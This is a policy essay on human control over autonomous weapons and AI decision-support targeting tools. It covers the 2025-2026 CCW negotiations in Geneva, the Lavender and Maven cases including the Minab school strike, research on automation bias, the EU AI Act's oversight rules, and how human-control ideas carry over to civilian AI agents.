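In 2023 the CCW's parties asked a Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva to formulate elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems "without prejudging its nature", leaving open whether it would be a treaty. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, collected provisional agreements in a "rolling text". Its central phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combined "appropriate" and "judgement" from the United States' wording with "control" from the campaign's.

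The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), treats such judgment and control as "needed to ensure" that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law, in particular IHL. It then lists measures by which states "should" provide them. Most of the measures fit the campaign's components:

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | Component it serves |
|---|---|
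| A human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command and with regard for ethics | Decision-making |
| Testing, training and instructions help commanders and operators understand what the system can and cannot do | Decision-making |
| The system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without a human, including through real-time machine learning | Technological |
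| People can deactivate the system in time, and/or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself | Technological |
| Users limit target types, duration, area and the number of engagements | Operational |
| The system stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects | Operational |

The draft omits one item from the campaign's list, a measure to give the operator time to deliberate. Because the deactivation measure says "and/or", the commander in the example could satisfy it with a munition that destroys itself after 20 minutes, though that would not help the villagers at minute ten. On this point the compromise leaves out the power to reverse an attack, which was HRW's original reason for wanting the word "control".

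The phrase also makes control a means of obeying the law, so it leaves out HRW's moral argument that a machine should not choose whom to kill, however lawfully it behaves. In May 2025, HRW complained that the chair's background paper on human control dealt only with IHL and left out human rights law, ethics and security. HRW wanted rules that would also apply to police forces.

In the same statement, HRW objected to the word "context" and demanded that the level of control determine which settings are acceptable, rather than the reverse. To support the comparison with cluster munitions, the speaker reported seeing their effects in populated areas in every conflict zone where he or she had documented their use.

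The analogy is persuasive about the risk of misuse, but changing the order would not remove that risk. A state could break a rule that confined a weapon to the desert because its operators had little control, just as it could break one that permitted little control because the weapon was in the desert. HRW's order does shift the burden of proof, because a state that wanted to move the weapon into a town would first have to show that its operators had enough control to use it there.

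In January 2026, Human Rights Watch asked for an explicit ban on systems that by their nature cannot be used with meaningful human control, and said that this mattered more than whether the text called the control "meaningful" or "context-appropriate". It objected that the draft included a duty for states to provide control but did not prohibit weapons that could not have it, and that the draft's existing prohibitions largely repeated international humanitarian law. It also wanted the chair to restore a deleted passage under which the effects of a weapon had to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for its use.

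That passage matters in practice because a commander who cannot predict what a munition will do gains little from a briefing on the target area, and investigators who cannot trace why it struck a bus will struggle to say who was at fault. By July 2026 similar language was back in the draft. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep it, but noted that the draft had lost another provision, which limited targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. The bus is a lawful target only during the military journey, and an autonomous weapon may arrive after that journey has ended, a risk that is much lower with a tank.

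### The report of September 2026

At the experts' final meeting, Docherty asked them to adopt the draft as it stood or a stronger one. Her 1 September statement for Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), defended paragraph 36, which set out the measures for control and judgment. The chair had proposed revisions, and Docherty also asked that "human" be linked to both nouns, since "control" alone need not mean control by a person.

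She seems to have lost that point. According to a machine transcript published by the United Nations, Turkey's delegate referred to the text's wording as "control and human judgment" on the evening of 4 September. In den Bosch used the same phrase when he presented the adopted report the following week. The surrounding provisions make the change less harmful, since they place the weapons under a responsible human command and rule out any transfer of responsibility to machines. Still, the new word order would help a government that wanted to count an automated safeguard as "control".

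The group adopted its report by consensus that night. It kept a description of the weapons, a requirement for control and human judgment, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law. According to 日本時事新聞, states should also set suitable limits on the scale, targets, duration and area of an operation, be able to stop or disable the system where feasible, and guard against biased data and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

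Human Rights Watch nonetheless called the report "significantly watered down" and blamed certain states, including Russia and the United States. The report no longer referred to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, or design and development. HRW also found that the report's scope had narrowed from international law in general to IHL alone. In den Bosch described the scope as "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is slightly wider because human rights law continues to apply in wartime, though neither description covers policing.

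The loss of predictability is the most serious for the campaign's standard, because Docherty had listed it first, with reliability, among the technological components. The report keeps part of the idea. In den Bosch said that its measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances. But it is easier to claim that a user understands a system in general than to show that its behaviour is predictable, and the deleted words would have been more useful to a weapons tester.

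Before the adoption, Turkey's delegate said that the references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. HRW would accept much of the point about constant control, because it said in 2025 that absolute human control was unnecessary. The disagreement is over whether the words add anything to the law. If Turkey is right, a state that already considers its weapons lawful need not change them. Turkey also said that the group's work should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument.

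### The Review Conference

HRW considered the report a sufficient basis for negotiations. It counted 76 states that now supported negotiations, including 70 of the 128 parties to the CCW, a majority. Austria had been disappointed by late deletions but reached the same conclusion, and told the preparatory meeting that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would settle nothing.

The proposals for the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, differed widely. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. A protocol is a treaty attached to the CCW that binds only the states that join it. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each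 of two years, with a draft by 2028. The United States proposed a first edition of its non-binding document by the end of 2029.

Most governments favoured negotiation. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Other totals are lower because they measure firmer commitments. Stop Killer Robots, quoted by Edwards (2026) in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, counted 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument and about a dozen against. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in favour (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). None of these majorities could decide the matter, because the CCW acts by consensus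 and a single objection can block a decision.

Russia used that power from the first day, blocking the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's speaking rights, according to Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official interviewed in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and spent the week in informal talks.

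*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the text through the last night. Supporters of a treaty first gave up a plain "protocol" and accepted an instrument that would mix binding and non-binding provisions but be presumed to be a protocol. They then gave up that presumption. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft on the screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the other phrase was gone. Løvold, who clearly favours a treaty, also holds the United States responsible. Washington had opposed binding rules and helped to weaken the text earlier in the week, but he reports only Russian objections from the final hours.

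Under the decision, the GGE will work by consensus in 2027 and 2028 to draw up an instrument that sets out how IHL applies to the weapons and how states should implement it. It will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report to the parties in 2028. Its report must recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The conference also endorsed the elements from September, so the weakened wording on control is now the starting point.

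In *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021), Human Rights Watch complained that the previous Review Conference had produced only a weak mandate, under which states would "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Five years later, states have made slow progress: they have agreed to elaborate an instrument and have a set of elements to work from. Delegates who draft a text by consensus will bargain over it whether or not the mandate calls this negotiation. The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" probably matters more than the choice of verb, because without those words Russia or the United States can argue that a document merely restating IHL would fulfil the mandate.

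HRW had warned on 12 November, in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), that a failure to act decisively would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots said delaying a binding instrument put civilians at risk. Some governments may now negotiate outside the CCW, as others did in the Oslo Process, which produced a ban on cluster munitions in 2008. Rauf thought this would depend on what the next two years of talks achieve and whether the majority has the will to leave. A treaty made outside the CCW could define meaningful human control without Russian or American consent, but it would not bind either country unless they joined.

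## Human control in decision-support tools and civilian AI

The elements endorsed in Geneva concern weapons that select and engage targets themselves. Armies also use decision-support systems, software that recommends a target to a person who then approves or rejects it. This software does not fire weapons, so it falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapons system. But if the person approves whatever it recommends, the software in practice determines who is killed.

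### Lavender and the 20-second review

Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military has used in Gaza. One of them, Lavender, scores residents on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. HRW believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses "positive unlabeled learning", in which an algorithm finds patterns shared by people already under suspicion, then searches for them in the rest of the population. A 2021 book by the head of Israel's signals intelligence unit suggests that these patterns might include sharing a chat group with a suspect or repeatedly changing phones. Officers reportedly set the score above which a person may become a target.

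HRW concluded that the tools are not autonomous weapons systems, because a human separately decides on each attack. But it found that they raise similar problems, since nobody can check how Lavender arrives at a score and the output looks more objective than it is. HRW could not establish when the military used the tools or what other intelligence its officers consulted. The military refers only to a "database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources".

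Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites +972 Magazine's reporting on the human review. Intelligence officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name and often confirmed only that the target was male, although they knew that some of the names were wrong. One officer described the role as a rubber stamp.

If the reporting is accurate, the decision-making components of control were almost entirely missing. An officer cannot find out in 20 seconds whether a man is a fighter, and has no way of knowing why the man's score is high. People did make one decision with large effects when they set the threshold, since lowering it would add many names to the list at once. Setting the threshold gave them control over a policy, but the campaign asks for human control over each attack.

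### Policing and human rights

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), co-written with the Harvard clinic, returns to policing, the subject of *Shaking the Foundations*. HRW doubts that a machine could defuse a situation by talking to a suspect, so that lethal force remains a last resort. It adds that people might not know how to act around an armed machine, which could mistake their fear for a threat. At a demonstration, HRW argues, the machine would have difficulty distinguishing peaceful protesters from violent ones, and the prospect of encountering it might deter people from attending.

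HRW's objections concern weapons that fire without human approval, but two of them apply equally to decision-support tools. Developing and training such systems would probably require mass surveillance, which violates the right to privacy even if someone later reviews the output. And an operator who does not understand why the software selected a person cannot tell whether race or gender influenced the choice.

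The dignity argument is harder to extend to decision-support tools, because a person did decide to attack the people on Lavender's list. HRW would have to say that 20 seconds of attention is too little to count as a decision. That is plausible, but it makes dignity depend on how carefully someone deliberated, and soldiers who use no software also kill people after very little thought.

### The June 2026 briefing

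In a briefing for UN talks on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, Human Rights Watch (HRW) called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until states agree on safeguards. It also called for meaningful human control over all systems used in military operations, "including with regard to speed and scale", so that the work stays within users' cognitive capacities. Taken literally, this second demand would cover software that orders spare parts, though HRW says it is most concerned with targeting. The phrase "as the basis for" is unclear, since analysts usually combine several sources and could say that the AI was only one of them.

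HRW's best argument here is based on existing law. Which precautions are feasible depends partly on how much time the attackers have. HRW argues that an army that shortens the time for checking by choosing faster software cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. A government could accept this argument without accepting the phrase "meaningful human control".

The emphasis on scale is also right. Suppose a system wrongly nominates 4 targets in every 100 and reviewers catch half of the errors. At 100 nominations a day, 2 wrong ones get through. At 1,000 a day, 20 get through even if the reviewers are just as careful. If they rush and catch only a quarter of the errors, 30 get through.

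### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States began its air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used Palantir's decision-support program, the Maven Smart System, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, counts more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 within a month. The pace does not show how long anyone examined each target, because planners had compiled many of them years earlier.

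One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, and Iranian state media gave a higher one. The press has offered several accounts of the cause:

- In March, The New York Times reported that military investigators had made a preliminary finding that the strike relied on outdated targeting data. Claude, a language model made by the company Anthropic, did not directly create targets, according to The New York Times (2026), but worked with Maven to identify points of interest.
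- Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former officials who blamed human analysts. The analysts had missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, as well as public information about the school.
- The Los Angeles Times, as The Decoder relates, reported that investigators found a missed note from an intelligence analyst and computer systems that did not exchange data.
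- CNN's sources, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, said that the targeting platform had displayed alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that staff ignored them for "expediency".
- Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human made the final decision.

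These accounts are mostly compatible, since Maven could have recommended a site from a database that people had failed to update. They differ on how much the software was to blame, and the Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November. In none of them did a machine attack without human approval. If CNN's sources are right, automation bias also describes the event poorly, because the software gave a correct warning and people overrode it.

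In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called the reliance on old intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, linked this to human control when he told O'Connor that operators have too little time to check that targets are legitimate. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reported that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September also warned that human approval might not be enough.

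Albergotti's sources thought that AI might have prevented the strike, since even an internet search would have found the school. That may be true of this case, but *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early American use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm.

The Pentagon was also in a public dispute with Anthropic at the time. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* linked the dispute to the department's pursuit of autonomous weapons and reported that Anthropic had been labeled a "supply chain risk". Albergotti writes that AI companies, including Anthropic, have publicly worried that the military will ask language models to make targeting decisions. A ban on autonomous weapons alone would not have settled the question of control in Iran, because Claude's reported role there was to support human decision-makers.

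### Do reviewers catch the machine's errors?

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares how cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, and members of the general public respond to advice from an AI decision-support system. The researchers recorded whether participants followed the advice when it was wrong and rejected it when it was right. The rate of automation bias was 3.9 percent in one sample (20 cases) and 9.0 percent in the other (143 cases). The experiment covered only errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice. It did not cover errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem because the software has not flagged it, and a school missing from a database is closer to this second kind.

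In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a randomised experiment, 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had extracted from company reports. They corrected the AI less often when a correction took extra work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that people who viewed AI more favourably also corrected it less, and that the strength of automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. The experiment did not involve weapons, but its result suggests that a targeting screen would weaken human control if approval took one click and rejection required a written explanation, even though the operator would be free to refuse.

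Other evidence supports AI assistance. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that cited passages from the case file for people reviewing debt cases. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, review time fell by more than 25 percent, and errors about the debtor's address fell by 48 percent. These results show that a heading in HRW's briefing, which states that AI "degrades rather than augments" decision-making, is not true in general. However, they measure overall accuracy, not how often reviewers caught the assistant's mistakes. A court reviewer can also look up the cited passage, while an officer looking at a Lavender score has nothing equivalent to check.

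These studies cast the most doubt on understanding, time and the ability to intervene, since a person can formally have all three and still let errors through. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that itself needs testing, including its timing and the ways it fails. An army could test its own reviewers by inserting known errors into the queue of proposed targets and counting how many they stop. If they stop fewer as the queue lengthens, the army has a basis for limiting the number of targets per reviewer per hour, a limit that the campaign's list of operational components does not include.

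### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more general account of meaningful human control in 2018. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises its two conditions. "Tracking" requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons. "Tracing" requires an identifiable person who understood the behaviour and could influence it, so that others can hold that person responsible.

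On this account, Lavender may fail the tracking condition even with a slower review, unless the reviewer brings in better evidence. The relevant reason for attacking a man is that he is a fighter, and a score that rises when he changes phones responds to something else. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name is also a poor candidate for tracing, and the officer who set the threshold, knowing the error rate, is a better one. In Minab, the target list did not reflect that children were attending school there, so tracking failed whether or not AI was involved.

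The conditions do not require a person to approve each action. A system could meet both while acting alone if it reliably responded to the right reasons and operated under someone who understood it. This makes the account useful for driverless cars, where nobody can approve every turn of the wheel, but HRW would reject the same conclusion for weapons. It is also hard to test whether a system responds to reasons or to something that coincides with them in the test data.

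### The European Union's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns part of the idea into law. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities.

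Most of this matches the campaign's components. The list omits time to deliberate, as did the December 2025 draft in Geneva. The Act requires only that oversight suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use, which is close to the "context-appropriate" wording that HRW disliked. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard if corrections remain laborious.

The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore covers software that ranks job applicants but leaves software that nominates people for air strikes to IHL and national rules. Police systems have no general exemption, so the Act covers some of the uses that worried HRW in 2025.

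### From attacks to continuous action

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance, to the familiar positions in and on the loop. It also notes that these models assume a classifier, whose output a person receives. An AI agent carries out a long series of actions itself. The campaign's components still have counterparts, as in the case of an agent that buys supplies for a company:

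| Component | Weapon | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The operator knows what the weapon will attack | The manager knows which purchases it tends to get wrong |
| Time | The operator can deliberate before launch | Large payments wait a day before they become final |
| Intervention | The operator can abort the attack | The manager can cancel orders and cut off access |
| Bounded operation | Limits on area, duration and target type | A spending cap and a list of approved suppliers |

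HRW's reasons for requiring human control over weapons apply less well to civilian AI. Distinction and proportionality are irrelevant when software orders printer paper, as is the claim that a machine cannot respect the life it takes. The accountability gap is usually narrower there too, because an injured customer can sue a company for negligence without proving that anyone intended harm, and the company lacks the military's wartime immunity.

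Attack-by-attack control makes sense because attacks are separate events and nobody can undo a death. An AI purchasing agent may take thousands of small steps a day, most of them reversible. A manager who had to approve each one would soon be approving them with little scrutiny, as officers reportedly did with the names Lavender generated. It would be better to require approval only for the few steps that are costly or hard to undo, and to supervise the rest through limits, logs and spot checks.

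Some civilian decisions can be only partly reversed. An agency can restore a benefit it stopped by mistake, but the family may have lost its home by then. A person should therefore review such a case before the payments stop, with enough time and information to reach a different conclusion from the software's.
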